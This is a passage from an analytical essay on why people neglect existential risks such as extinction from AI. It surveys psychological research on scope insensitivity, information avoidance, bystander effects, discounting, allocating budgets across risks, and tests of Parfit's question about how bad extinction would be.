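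People can also learn caution from experience. South Koreans lived through an outbreak of the MERS coronavirus in 2015, and in 2020 they responded to COVID-19 when most other countries had yet to act. Yet they pay little attention to North Korean missile tests, of which there were 147 between 1984 and March 2020. Caution also fades. Hertwig and Wulff cite a study of 1,300 settlements in which people moved back towards the river in the second generation after a major flood. Yudkowsky cites research showing that managers on flood plains treat the largest flood they have recently seen as the largest worth preparing for. Dams and levees stop small floods, and people then take fewer precautions, so the rare large flood does enough damage to raise the yearly average.

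In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, Weber (2006) used this research to explain why the public worried less about global warming than climate scientists did. Few Americans had suffered from it, while some of the scientists had watched the Arctic change. She expected people to learn from the damage eventually, though perhaps too late.

Learning from experience better explains why people judge a danger to be unlikely than why they fail to notice it. Someone who says "it has never happened" has thought about the danger, at least briefly, but is relying on a record that would look the same even if the danger were real.

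### Why a thousand times the deaths adds so little

In the classic experiment on scope insensitivity, Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups how large a tax increase they would accept to cover oil ponds with nets and keep birds from drowning in them. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and the third 200,000. Yudkowsky reports average offers of $80, $78 and $88, so the offer rose by a tenth when the number of birds rose a hundredfold. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues think that people picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and base their offer on that picture.

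Some of this may be reasonable. A household that offers $80 for 2,000 birds could hardly afford $8,000 for 200,000. Each group was also asked about only one number of birds, so nobody knowingly offered nearly the same amount for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. Some people may have a sum in mind for "the environment" and give that sum whatever the question is.

Carson and Mitchell surveyed people about the risk of death from chlorinated drinking water, varying the stated risk between 0.004 and 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people. The highest risk was about 600 times the lowest, but the average amount people offered to pay rose only about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. Most households could have afforded more. If concern followed the same pattern for larger numbers of deaths, a catastrophe with a thousand times as many deaths would cause about four and a half times as much concern. The death of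 all 8.2 billion people would cause only about 5 per cent more concern than the death of four-fifths of them. This extrapolates far beyond one survey about tap water, but it shows how little extinction might stand out to people who think only about the number of deaths.

The psychologist Paul Slovic calls the dulling of feeling as numbers grow psychic numbing. In 1997 he and his colleagues found evidence that people value lives on a logarithmic scale, so that a rise from 10 million deaths to 100 million adds only as much concern as a rise from 10 to 100. Quist's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* describes a stronger claim, which the journalist Bryan Walsh takes from Slovic's work, that sympathy can begin to fade with the second victim, so people may care less about a large disaster than about a small one. The surveys on birds and water don't show this decline, because the offers stayed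 level or rose.

### Distance and the limits of worry

The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman theorize that people think about distant events in abstract terms, and Weber applies their theory to climate change. A hurricane due tomorrow brings to mind broken windows and a flooded kitchen, while coastal flooding in fifty years remains abstract. Abstract ideas stir little emotion, and Weber argues that people take precautions mainly when they feel worried. She offers this as a possible explanation for inaction on climate change but does not test it directly.

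Weber also describes how people discount the future. They care much less about a cost a year away than about one today, but care almost equally about costs five and six years away. She says this mostly restates the behaviour without explaining it. In an experiment that comes closer to explaining it, she and her colleagues prompted people to think of reasons for waiting before reasons for having something now, and most of the impatience disappeared. Neglect of the future may therefore depend partly on which thoughts come first, which would support the idea that people fail to notice what they would care about. But the experiment was about delaying consumption, and the result may not carry over to a catastrophe decades away.

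Weber also suggests that people have a finite pool of worry, so worrying more about one thing makes them worry less about others. In a study she describes, Argentine farmers rated four worries from 0 to 10, then rated them again after receiving a forecast of bad growing weather. Their worry about the climate rose and their worry about politics fell, although the political situation had not changed. Farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with a correlation of about −0.5. Her other example is that Americans seemed less concerned about the environment after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If she is right, a war or a rise in food prices could make people worry less about AI.

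The polls on extinction give some evidence against the idea that people have a fixed pool of worry. If they did, those who worried more about one threat would worry less about others, but in YouGov's 2023 survey several of the worries were positively correlated. A list of top issues, however, does have a fixed size. A voter who may choose only two has to drop one to add AI, even if they are as worried as ever about the one they drop.

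Weber found that people often stop after a single precaution, apparently because it relieves the worry that prompted it. For example, farmers who could store grain on their farms were less likely to irrigate or to sign up for crop insurance. Some may have needed insurance less, but the habit would be a serious problem in a world that faces several existential risks.

### Dividing money between several risks

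Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, tested people who knew about the dangers. Their experiments rely on the fact that humanity has to survive every existential risk. If the risks are independent, its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. With seven such risks, each with a 10 per cent chance of happening, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.9^7, or about 48 per cent. Yudkowsky had already warned that people underestimate the chance that at least one such danger will strike.

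The product rule favours spending on the worst risks. Suppose humanity has a 4 per cent chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40 per cent chance of surviving another. Elga and colleagues point out that raising the 4 per cent to 9 is better than raising the 40 per cent to 80, because the chance of surviving both is then 3.6 per cent (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2 per cent (4% × 80%).

Elga and colleagues also prove a formula for the best split of a budget between risks, assuming that every dollar spent on a given risk brings the same improvement. For each risk, let *s* be the chance of surviving it if nobody spends anything, and *a* the amount by which spending the whole budget on it would raise that chance. They call the ratio *s*/*a* complacency. It is high when a risk is mild even without spending, or when spending does little to reduce it. With two risks that both deserve some money, the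 best share for each is one half, plus the average of the two ratios, minus the risk's own ratio.

Suppose the chance of surviving risk A is 10 per cent, the chance of surviving risk B is 40 per cent, and a $100 million budget would raise either chance by 50 percentage points. The ratios are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for A and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for B, with an average of 0.5. Risk A should therefore get 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8 of the money, and risk B 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2.

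| Spent on A and B | Chance of surviving A | Chance of surviving B | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| $0 and $100 million | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| $50 million each | 35% | 65% | 22.75% |
| $100 million and $0 | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| $80 million and $20 million | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Reducing one risk helps only if humanity also survives the other. Before any spending, a percentage point gained against A adds 0.4 of a point to the overall chance of survival, while a point gained against B adds only 0.1. The even split, which looks fair and prudent, leaves that chance 2.25 points lower than the best split would, a loss of about 185 million expected lives in a world of 8.2 billion people.

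The participants, all from the United States, played the director of an organisation with $100 million to divide among three risks. They saw the chance of each disaster and how far spending would reduce it. In the first experiment, 783 people passed the checks, and each worked on six of 120 problems. They spread the money too evenly. Evenness was measured on a scale from 0 (one risk gets everything) to about 1.10 (three equal shares). The best allocations averaged 0.83 and the participants' averaged 1.03. Participants gave more to risks that spending reduced more, but they took too little account of the starting chance of survival. In a simple model of their choices, the starting chance had about a quarter, and the effectiveness of spending about four-fifths, of the weight that the best allocations required.

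Some of the evenness may come from averaging. Elga and colleagues seem to have measured it on the average allocation for each problem, and those averages could look even if each person put all their money on one risk but different people chose different risks. Averaging would not explain why people responded so much less to the odds of survival than to the effectiveness of spending.

A second experiment, with 1,289 other people, presented the same problems in two new ways. One version gave the chance of avoiding each disaster rather than suffering it. The other also gave the factor by which the whole budget would multiply the chance of survival, which is enough to work out the best split. Neither version improved the allocations. The multiplying factors seem to have confused people, since 59 per cent of them failed the check question, compared with 35 per cent in the first experiment.

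These people could not have overlooked the risks, and their assigned goal was humanity's survival. They still got it wrong because they considered the odds and the effectiveness of spending separately when they needed the ratio. Reminding them that extinction is possible would not have helped. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with the total risk it would leave, but they did not test this.

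The error loses much of the possible benefit only when the risks are very high. Ord estimates the risk from AI at 10 per cent and from engineered pandemics at 3 per cent. On those figures, cutting the AI risk by one percentage point lowers the combined risk by 0.97 of a point, and cutting the pandemic risk by one point lowers it by 0.90. If money worked equally well on both, a modest budget split evenly would lose less than 4 per cent of the possible benefit. Elga and colleagues acknowledge that returns usually diminish as spending grows, which makes it more sensible to spread the money. The experiment concerns how people divide an existing budget, so it cannot explain why the world's budget for these risks is small.

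### When the same habits make people more afraid

People can learn about human extinction only from descriptions, and they often give too much weight to risks they learn about this way. Hertwig and colleagues illustrate this with a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. Parents who read that figure may refuse the vaccine, while doctors who have given thousands of uneventful injections recommend it. Psychologists have also used this overweighting to explain why people buy lottery tickets and insurance. By this reasoning, someone who reads that AI has a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity may be more alarmed than that probability warrants.

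Most people have been told about these dangers and have also lived for years without seeing them happen. Hertwig and Wulff find that experience often influences people more than a warning does, especially when the warning comes after a run of safe outcomes. People who use AI every week without harm should therefore worry less about it, but YouGov's 2023 survey found the opposite.

Research on dread also suggests that people could fear AI more than the odds justify. Weber describes Slovic's work on 81 hazards, in which people most feared those that seemed catastrophic and beyond their control. Another group of hazards stood out for being new and poorly understood. Weber used this to explain why climate change, which seems gradual and familiar, frightens people so little. An AI that escapes human control is new, uncontrollable and catastrophic, so it ought to frighten people a great deal.

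A detailed story can make a danger seem more likely too. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which one group of professional analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance of both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland, and gave a higher figure, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. A story of how AI takes over, with dates and named companies, may be persuasive for the same reason, even though every added detail makes it less probable. Yudkowsky admits he once gave a 90 per cent chance that somebody would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018, a forecast that later seemed to him "complete gibberish".

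Anyone who knows this research can find a bias to explain either too little fear or too much. Yudkowsky warned readers that any true idea they disliked would resemble some known error, and advised them to look for factual mistakes before diagnosing anyone's psychology. A voter who ranks AI below food prices may be insensitive to the scale of a danger and still have the ranking right. Showing that the voter is wrong requires estimates of the danger and of how much spending could reduce it, which psychology experiments can't provide.

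## Why people who know of the danger look away or leave it to others

In a poll by The Argument, a quarter of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but left it off their list of top issues. Some may find the thought too unpleasant to dwell on. Others may have correctly concluded that nothing they do will make much difference.

### Looking away

Günther Anders, a German philosopher who fled the Nazis and later campaigned against nuclear weapons, argued in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Man", 1956) that people's ability to imagine had fallen behind their ability to make things. They can bomb hundreds of thousands to death, he argued, but they cannot mourn or repent on that scale. He later called his contemporaries "inverted utopians" because they had built something they could not imagine, whereas ordinary utopians imagine a world they cannot build.

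Anders thought people were unable to imagine the danger, so he did not expect more facts to help. He wanted people to stretch their imaginations and find the courage to be afraid. But people can often act on numbers they cannot picture. Engineers supply water to nine million Londoners, for example, without being able to imagine each one. A weak imagination does most harm when people act only once they feel worried, and Weber thinks this is usually how people come to take precautions.

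In 1962 the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of Hiroshima. Many told him that they had stopped feeling anything soon after the explosion, although they could see what was happening around them. Lifton called this psychic numbing, the term that Slovic later used for people's response to large numbers. By the 1980s Lifton was applying the idea to Americans who had never seen a nuclear explosion. He thought they led a double life, knowing that a war could kill them at any moment but carrying on as if it could not. Their situation was very different from that of the survivors he had interviewed, and his claim faces the same objection as Schell's account, that many Americans did not expect a war.

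Experiments on information avoidance give firmer evidence, because researchers can observe people declining to find something out. In one that Jason Dana and colleagues published in 2007, students chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. Some knew that a stranger would get $1 if they took the $6 and $5 if they took the $5, and 74 per cent of them took the $5. Others did not know which choice was better for the stranger but could find out for free by pressing a button, and 44 per cent never pressed it. In this second group, when taking $6 would in fact leave the stranger with $1, only 38 per cent took the $5.

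People put off learning things that threaten a belief, make them feel bad or would oblige them to act, according to reviews cited in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), which looks for the same habit in AI systems. The obligation matters most to people with a decision to make, such as an engineer at an AI company or a minister with a bill to sign. Most voters have no such decision, so they are more likely to be avoiding the bad feelings. Similarly, most people who have a parent with Huntington's disease, which is fatal and has no cure, choose not to take the genetic test.

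*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) suggests that reluctance to think about death is one reason warnings of extinction from AI have not mobilised the public. In a test of messages on 1,063 people, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while threats to jobs and children did best. People who are too frightened to think about extinction would respond more to a message about their jobs, but so would people who find extinction far-fetched, and the ranking alone cannot distinguish the two groups.

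Whether people are avoiding a danger or have never thought much about it matters to anyone who wants to warn them. Peter Sandman (2016), in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, compares denial to a circuit breaker that trips when fear becomes unbearable. A woman who is terrified of breast cancer may avoid checking for lumps, and a more alarming leaflet will make her less likely to check. The same leaflet might work on someone who had never thought much about cancer. This is Sandman's judgement as an adviser to companies and governments on how to talk about risk, and he offers no test of it on extinction.

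Most people told pollsters in September 2026 that they saw at least a moderate risk from AI. If many people were denying the danger in Sandman's sense, they would have said they saw none. Any avoidance must therefore mostly affect how long people think about the danger, since they readily acknowledge it when asked.

### Nothing to be done

*An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (Fond, Volmert and colleagues, 2016) investigates why Americans cared so little about nuclear weapons. The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how people think about social problems, did the research to help campaigners for disarmament. In the spring of 2016, its researchers interviewed 20 leaders in technology, entertainment, business and communications for about an hour and a half each, and 32 people on the streets of Brooklyn and Chicago for 10 to 15 minutes each.

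The interviewees already knew that nuclear weapons were dangerous, and many brought up Hiroshima themselves. One man said that he did not worry about a third world war every day, but that news of a conflict sometimes made him imagine one. When the interviewer asked what went through his mind, he replied, "I try not to think about it." Another hoped that nobody would "blow us all up" and gave it little more thought. Many left the problem to governments or the United Nations, including a man who wanted the government out of health care. Fond and colleagues call this a "cognitive escape hatch".

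Most of the leaders gave disarmament a very low priority. One laughed at the question and ranked it twentieth on a list of five issues. Another said the other causes were ones "I feel that I can contribute to". Fond and colleagues conclude that people stay out of the issue because they lack interest and feel powerless, and that lack of awareness has little to do with it.

Their interviews only partly support this. Several people thought the threat had ended with the Cold War, and one of the leaders ranked disarmament low because it was "already trending the right way". These people judged the danger to be small, which is a different explanation. Fond and colleagues don't count how many people gave each kind of answer, and only 5 of the 52 called themselves conservative.

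The leaders were also willing to work on climate change and income inequality, which no individual can solve either. They seem to have felt able to influence a problem when there was a recognised thing to do about it. Someone who worries about the climate can insulate a house or join one of hundreds of organisations, but there are fewer obvious things to do about warheads, and AI is probably more like warheads in this respect. Even voting gives people little way to act on a fear of AI, because neither party has won much trust on it.

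Sandman separates the belief that nothing can help from the belief that nothing *I* do can help. Drivers can list ways to avoid a crash, such as slowing down or staying at home when drunk drivers are likely to be out, but few people could write a similar list for an AI takeover. He thinks the resulting fatalism is sometimes denial and sometimes a rational decision not to worry about a problem one cannot solve. Such a decision is a considered judgement, and perhaps a sensible one, since worry is unpleasant and does no good if it doesn't lead to action.

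Interviews cannot show that people would act if there were something they could do, but research on health warnings gives this idea some support. A 2000 review by Kim Witte and Mike Allen found that frightening messages changed behaviour most when they also convinced people that they could protect themselves. When the messages failed to convince them, people became more defensive. These findings may not apply to campaigning for AI safety, because a campaigner gets almost none of the benefit, while someone who stops smoking gets most of it.

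### Other people's calm

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked people to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then let smoke in through a vent in the wall. According to a textbook chapter from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, people who were alone noticed the smoke in about 5 seconds, and 75 per cent of them reported it within four minutes. In groups of three, the first person to notice took over 20 seconds, and only 12 per cent of groups reported the smoke within four minutes. Five of the eight groups never reported it, even when it filled the room.

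If each member of a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a person alone (75 per cent), and had decided independently, at least one would have reported it in 98 per cent of groups (1 − 0.25^3). Somebody did so in only 38 per cent. In another version, the participant sat with two people who secretly worked for the experimenters and ignored the smoke. According to the forum post *Bystander Apathy*, 10 per cent of participants in this version reported it. The participants seemed to be in danger themselves, so self-interest was not enough to make most of them act.

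Eight groups make a small sample, but later research supports the general result. A 2011 meta-analysis, which CNM also describes, combined more than 105 studies with over 7,500 participants and found that people help more when fewer others are present. This effect was smaller when the need for help was obvious.

People in the smoke experiment may have expected somebody else to deal with the smoke, or they may have taken the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. Latané and Darley isolated the first cause, known as diffusion of responsibility, by putting participants in separate rooms with an intercom, so that they could not see how calm the others looked. Each heard another person apparently having a seizure. Eighty-five per cent of those who thought only they could hear it went for help, compared with 62 per cent of those who thought one other person was listening and 31 per cent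 of those who thought four others were.

The participants' companions were recordings. If there had been five real listeners, each with a 31 per cent chance of going for help, the victim would have had an 84 per cent chance of getting it (1 − 0.69^5), almost exactly the same as with a single listener.

The other cause is pluralistic ignorance, in which many people misjudge what the others privately think. CNM gives the example of a class that has understood none of the lesson. The teacher asks for questions, nobody raises a hand, and each student concludes that everyone else understood. Similarly, someone who is secretly afraid of AI may watch colleagues use it to write emails, conclude that they are not worried, and say nothing. The colleagues may draw the same conclusion about that person.

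To measure pluralistic ignorance, researchers have to ask people both what they think and what they believe others think. Peter Andre and colleagues did this for climate change in 125 countries. They found that 69 per cent of people were willing to give 1 per cent of their income to fight it, but people guessed that only 43 per cent were. Similar questions about extinction from AI would show whether the public makes the same mistake.

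The closest measurement for AI is a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field behind chatbots, reported in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). Respondents gave their own views and guessed how many colleagues would agree. On average, they guessed that 47 per cent thought existing methods, given more data and computing power, could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17 per cent did. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses made the largest errors on average.

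The researchers were much better at guessing views on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Fifty-eight per cent thought that AGI should be an important concern for the field, and they correctly guessed that opinion was divided. So researchers who worried about AGI in 2022 seem to have known that others shared their concern. Thirty-six per cent thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

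Even people who work on AI safety can misjudge each other's views. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, expected their community to see safety research as incompatible with making AI more capable, but most of them did not see it that way.

Campaigners think embarrassment about the subject spreads from person to person. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to stop companies from building AI far more capable than people. Its *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so people who sound ashamed of fearing extinction teach others to treat the fear as shameful. Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, says that elected officials he has met since mid-2023 responded better to direct talk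 about the danger than to milder topics such as deepfakes. This is one campaigner's impression of officials who were willing to talk to him. Since September 2026, anyone who follows the news has been able to read that most Americans share at least some of the worry, so fewer Americans should now be holding back because they wrongly think others are calm.

### What one person's effort is worth

Bostrom and Ord point out that each country gets only a small share of the benefit from preventing extinction. A single person gets far less. Suppose a $1,000 donation to safety research lowers the chance of extinction by one in 10 billion. If each of the world's 8.2 billion lives is worth $7 million, the figure Shulman and Thornley use for Americans, the donation does about $5.7 million worth of good. The donor's own share is $7 million divided by 10 billion, or 0.07 cents. A purely selfish person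 would keep the $1,000 even if the donation reduced the risk a million times as much, because their own share would then be only $700.

Safety from existential risk is a public good, so it depends on generosity or on governments. Many people do give money to causes that will never benefit them, but governments depend on voters, who have little reason to study the subject. The American economist Anthony Downs explained why in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter who spends a weekend reading about AI policy is very unlikely to change who governs. Economists use the term "rational ignorance" for staying uninformed because learning would take more time and effort than the expected benefit justifies.

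Rational ignorance could explain why so many people have heard that AI may cause extinction but haven't examined the arguments. But people learn a great deal about football, which gains them nothing, so lack of benefit can't be the whole explanation. They must also find reading about AI policy less enjoyable. Rational ignorance also doesn't explain why people who are already convinced of the danger look away or leave it to others, since they have already made the effort to learn about it.

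Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, thinks rare catastrophes are harder to manage than ordinary shared problems. In a tragedy of the commons, each herder adds cattle to a shared pasture until the grass is gone, but the herders can see it thinning and can agree on limits in time. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), Wiener argues that people get no such feedback from a catastrophe that has never happened. He also cites psychic numbing, and adds that the law cannot deter anyone from causing a catastrophe that would destroy the courts.

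The law does too little to deter companies from risking a catastrophe, even one that the courts would survive. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but a court could take no more than the company is worth, so the expected penalty is $10 billion. If the catastrophe killed everyone, there would be no penalty. The owners would be risking their own lives too, but everyone else would share that risk without sharing the profits.

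### Salaries and sales pitches

People who earn their living from AI have a further reason to play down the danger. The novelist Upton Sinclair complained that it is hard to make a man understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence less strictly when it supports what one wants to believe.

In a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, pairs of people read the same evidence about a road accident and tried to settle the lawsuit, with real money at stake. When they knew which side they were on before reading, 28 per cent of pairs failed to agree, compared with 6 per cent when they found out only afterwards. Having a side seems to have changed how they read the evidence. By the same reasoning, working at an AI company would be more likely to bias people who first read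 about the dangers of AI after joining.

The NLP survey is weak evidence that employment affects opinions about AI, though on a different subject. Eighty-two per cent of the academics thought that private firms had too much influence over the field, compared with 58 per cent of those in industry. Salaries may have swayed the industry respondents, but people who are comfortable with corporate influence are also more likely to take company jobs, and people in industry may know things about the companies that academics don't.

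People on both sides of the argument about AI risk attribute the other side's views to psychological motives. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses the reasons people give for their opinions on AI risk. Six speakers argued that researchers and institutions find the risks too unsettling to face, and that the resulting complacency and denial delay work on safety. One speaker on the other side argued that prominent men in science talk about existential risk because they are used to being the cleverest people around and AI threatens that status.

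The more common accusation is of a commercial motive. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) says that potential business revenue motivates some of the people in the debate. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that the industry uses talk of extinction to distract governments from harms that AI is already causing. American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI, but by September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the words of an open letter about existential risk.

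This shows that the warnings changed what governments talked about, but not why people issued them. AI also became far more capable between 2021 and 2023, which would have changed the conversation anyway. The September 2026 calls to slow development also seem hard to explain as a sales pitch, since a slowdown would cost the companies money. AlgorithmWatch's supporters could answer that safety rules burden small rivals more than large firms, or that calling for a slowdown costs the companies nothing until somebody enforces one.

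A company can profit from a warning that is true, so its motives are weak evidence about how likely extinction is. But suspicion of those motives can explain why a listener dismisses the warning. The people who told Public First that the warnings were marketing had a reason to ignore them without checking the arguments.

### When danger makes people impatient

Believing in the danger could even make people less willing to prevent it. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) start from an ordinary reason for wanting benefits soon: one may die before they arrive. Let *m* be a person's yearly chance of dying while humanity survives, and *M* the yearly chance of human extinction. A selfish person weights a benefit one year away by (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*), and by the same factor again for each further year. When both chances are small, this is a discount rate of about *m* + *M*.

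Growiec and Prettner then consider people who care about their descendants as much as themselves. In a population of constant size, each death is matched by a birth, so the children enjoy whatever their parents miss. The individual's risk of death, *m*, therefore drops out of the calculation, but the risk of extinction, *M*, remains because extinction kills the children too. A dying man who loves his grandchildren may plant an orchard for them, but he has less reason to if he expects humanity to end before the trees bear fruit.

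Suppose that people discount the future at 1 per cent a year for reasons other than extinction. A benefit 30 years off then keeps 74 per cent of its weight (1/1.01^30). If they come to believe in a yearly extinction risk of 2 per cent, their discount rate rises to 3 per cent and the benefit keeps only 41 per cent (1/1.03^30). Consider a project that costs $500 now and returns $1,000 in 30 years. The present value of that return falls from $742 to $412, which is less than the project costs, so they should cancel it. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who take extinction seriously will invest less in the long term, including in preventing extinction, which makes extinction more likely.

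The example assumes that the project leaves the risk of extinction unchanged, which is reasonable for a railway but not for a safety measure. Growiec and Prettner accept that their conclusion does not hold if people believe a measure will lower the risk. This is a large exception, since people rarely pay for a safety measure they expect to fail.

Greater danger can make an effective measure more or less attractive, depending on how the measure works. If every year humanity survives is equally good, the whole future is worth 1/0.01 = 100 times as much as the present year at a total discount rate of 1 per cent, and about 33 times as much at 3 per cent. The table keeps the discount rate for reasons other than extinction risk at 1 per cent and shows how much value a permanent cut in that risk adds, in multiples of the present year's value.

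| Permanent change in the yearly risk | Value if the risk starts at 0.5% | Value if the risk starts at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Cut by 0.1 percentage points | 4.8 years | 1.1 years |
| Cut by half | 13.3 years | 16.7 years |
| Cut to zero | 33.3 years | 66.7 years |

The paradox holds when people can reduce the risk only by a small, fixed amount. That reduction is worth less in a more dangerous world, because the remaining risk will probably destroy the benefit anyway. But halving or removing the risk is worth more in a more dangerous world, so greater danger should then make people more willing to invest.

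The effect also requires a very high annual risk of extinction. At 2 per cent a year, humanity would have a 45 per cent chance of dying out within 30 years. The Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change for the British government, assumed a risk of 0.1 per cent a year. At that rate, a benefit 30 years away loses only 3 per cent of its weight. Sandman recounts that a research group later presented this assumption as an estimate, and that *The Atlantic* then told readers they were more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. The group and the magazine both published corrections.

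Fear of extinction can make people less patient only if they were patient to begin with. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future at about 33 per cent a year on average. At that rate, a benefit 30 years away is worth almost nothing, whatever the risk of extinction. They also note that politicians mostly act as if the risk were zero, so impatience caused by fear of extinction can explain little of today's neglect. Such impatience would matter more if many people came to believe the danger was large.

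Growiec and Prettner offer no data on whether such a belief makes people impatient, but there is some from the Cold War. In 1986 the economist Joel Slemrod reported that Americans had tended to save less when the Doomsday Clock was closer to midnight, meaning that the atomic scientists who set it thought the world was closer to catastrophe. This is a correlation in one country over a few decades, and people who save less because they fear a war may still want their government to prevent it.

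## How bad and how urgent ordinary people judge human extinction to be

A person can dread dying in a catastrophe without minding much that humanity would end. The British philosopher Derek Parfit separated these two concerns in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two steps is bigger. Coghlan, in *What's The Worst That Could Happen?*, quotes his prediction that most people would call the step from peace to the first war bigger. Parfit thought the second step was "very much greater".

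In a world of 8.2 billion people, the first war would kill about 8.1 billion and the second only 82 million more, so someone who counts deaths will find the first step 99 times as large. Parfit's answer makes sense only if extinction destroys something besides the lives of the people it kills. He meant the progress that humanity might still make, above all in ethics, which he thought religious assumptions had long held back. Coghlan finds this too narrow and adds science, art and the variety of human cultures. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity carries on, many of them horribly and before their time, but others will survive them.

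### Testing Parfit's prediction

Philosophers often cited Parfit's prediction, but Schubert and colleagues were the first to test it, 35 years later. They first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 per cent said yes. On scales from 1 to 7, these people felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent extinction (an average of 6.0), and thought it more important for the government to fund prevention than areas such as education, health care and social security (5.4). But they expected the future to be only slightly better than the present (4.5, where 4 meant about as good), and those who expected less of it tended to judge extinction less bad. They were close to neutral on whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, which Bostrom's figures for the value of the future assume.

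For the main experiment, Schubert and colleagues recruited 1,251 people in Britain and changed Parfit's wording. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" because "peace" has pleasant associations, left the cause of the catastrophe open, and lowered the deaths in the middle outcome from 99 to 80 per cent to make recovery more believable. Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or the one between 80 and 100 per cent dying. Participants who chose the second were counted as judging extinction to be uniquely bad.

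Each participant read one of five versions, chosen at random. The first gave only the three outcomes. The second replaced the world's people with its zebras. In the third, the catastrophe killed nobody but left 80 or 100 per cent of people unable to have children. The fourth included a reminder of the long-term consequences, and an explanation that humanity could have a long future even if most people died, but none if everyone did. In the fifth, humanity would, if it survived, live for a very long time without war, crime or depression in a world "better than today in every conceivable way".

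Schubert and colleagues repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. They also gave the plain and excellent-future versions to 196 Oxford students and 71 people who called existential risk their most important cause. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad among those who gave the expected ranking and, in brackets, among everyone who read that version.

| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
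|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% (19%) | 19% (16%) | 37% (24%) | 86% (77%) |
| Zebras | 44% (40%) | 35% (32%) | | |
| Nobody dies, but people become sterile | 47% (38%) | 29% (26%) | | |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% (39%) | 39% (33%) | | |
| Excellent future | 77% (67%) | 67% (60%) | 77% (65%) | 95% (88%) |

As Parfit predicted, most people disagreed with him, while most of those devoted to reducing existential risk agreed. Schubert and colleagues take that agreement as a sign that the question captures something that motivates people in real life. But only 31 people in the devoted group saw the plain version of the question, and they came from a newsletter and social media groups whose readers have often met Parfit's argument. They may have learned the answer after taking up the cause.

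### Did people overlook the future?

Schubert and colleagues think people feel so strongly for the victims of a catastrophe that they concentrate on the deaths and neglect what follows. If so, people's answers partly reflect a failure to consider the long term, and more thought might bring them closer to Parfit's view.

The British answers divide into four groups of about equal size, assuming that neither prompt would have made anyone stop judging extinction uniquely bad. Without a prompt, 23 per cent found it uniquely bad. Another 27 per cent did so when reminded of the long term, and a further 26 or 27 per cent only when told that the future would be excellent. The remaining 23 per cent did not find it uniquely bad even then. The corresponding American groups were 19, 21, 27 and 33 per cent. Only the second group clearly fits a failure to notice. The third seems to have expected too little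 of the future for its loss to outweigh billions of deaths, and the fourth may have given the future little weight however good it would be.

The second group may also be smaller than it looks, because the reminder mentioned the possibility of recovery and the plain version did not. Someone who expected civilisation never to recover from losing four-fifths of its people would think that the first step already destroys most of the future, and would be right to call it the greater one. For this person the possibility of recovery would be new information, although Schubert has described the reminder as adding none. The excellent-future version described a better future, but it was also the only version to state that extinction would mean losing all human knowledge and culture for ever.

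Another difficulty is that the main percentages count only people who gave the expected ranking, with extinction as the worst outcome. This excludes people who misread the instructions, but also those who think it better for everyone to die than for a fifth of humanity to survive in hardship, and who therefore do not find extinction uniquely bad. With everyone included, the reminder raised the British share by 20 points instead of 27. The Oxford students' results change most. A third of those who read the plain version gave some other ranking, and including them cuts the share who found extinction uniquely bad from 37 to 24 per cent, not far from the 19 per cent of the British public.

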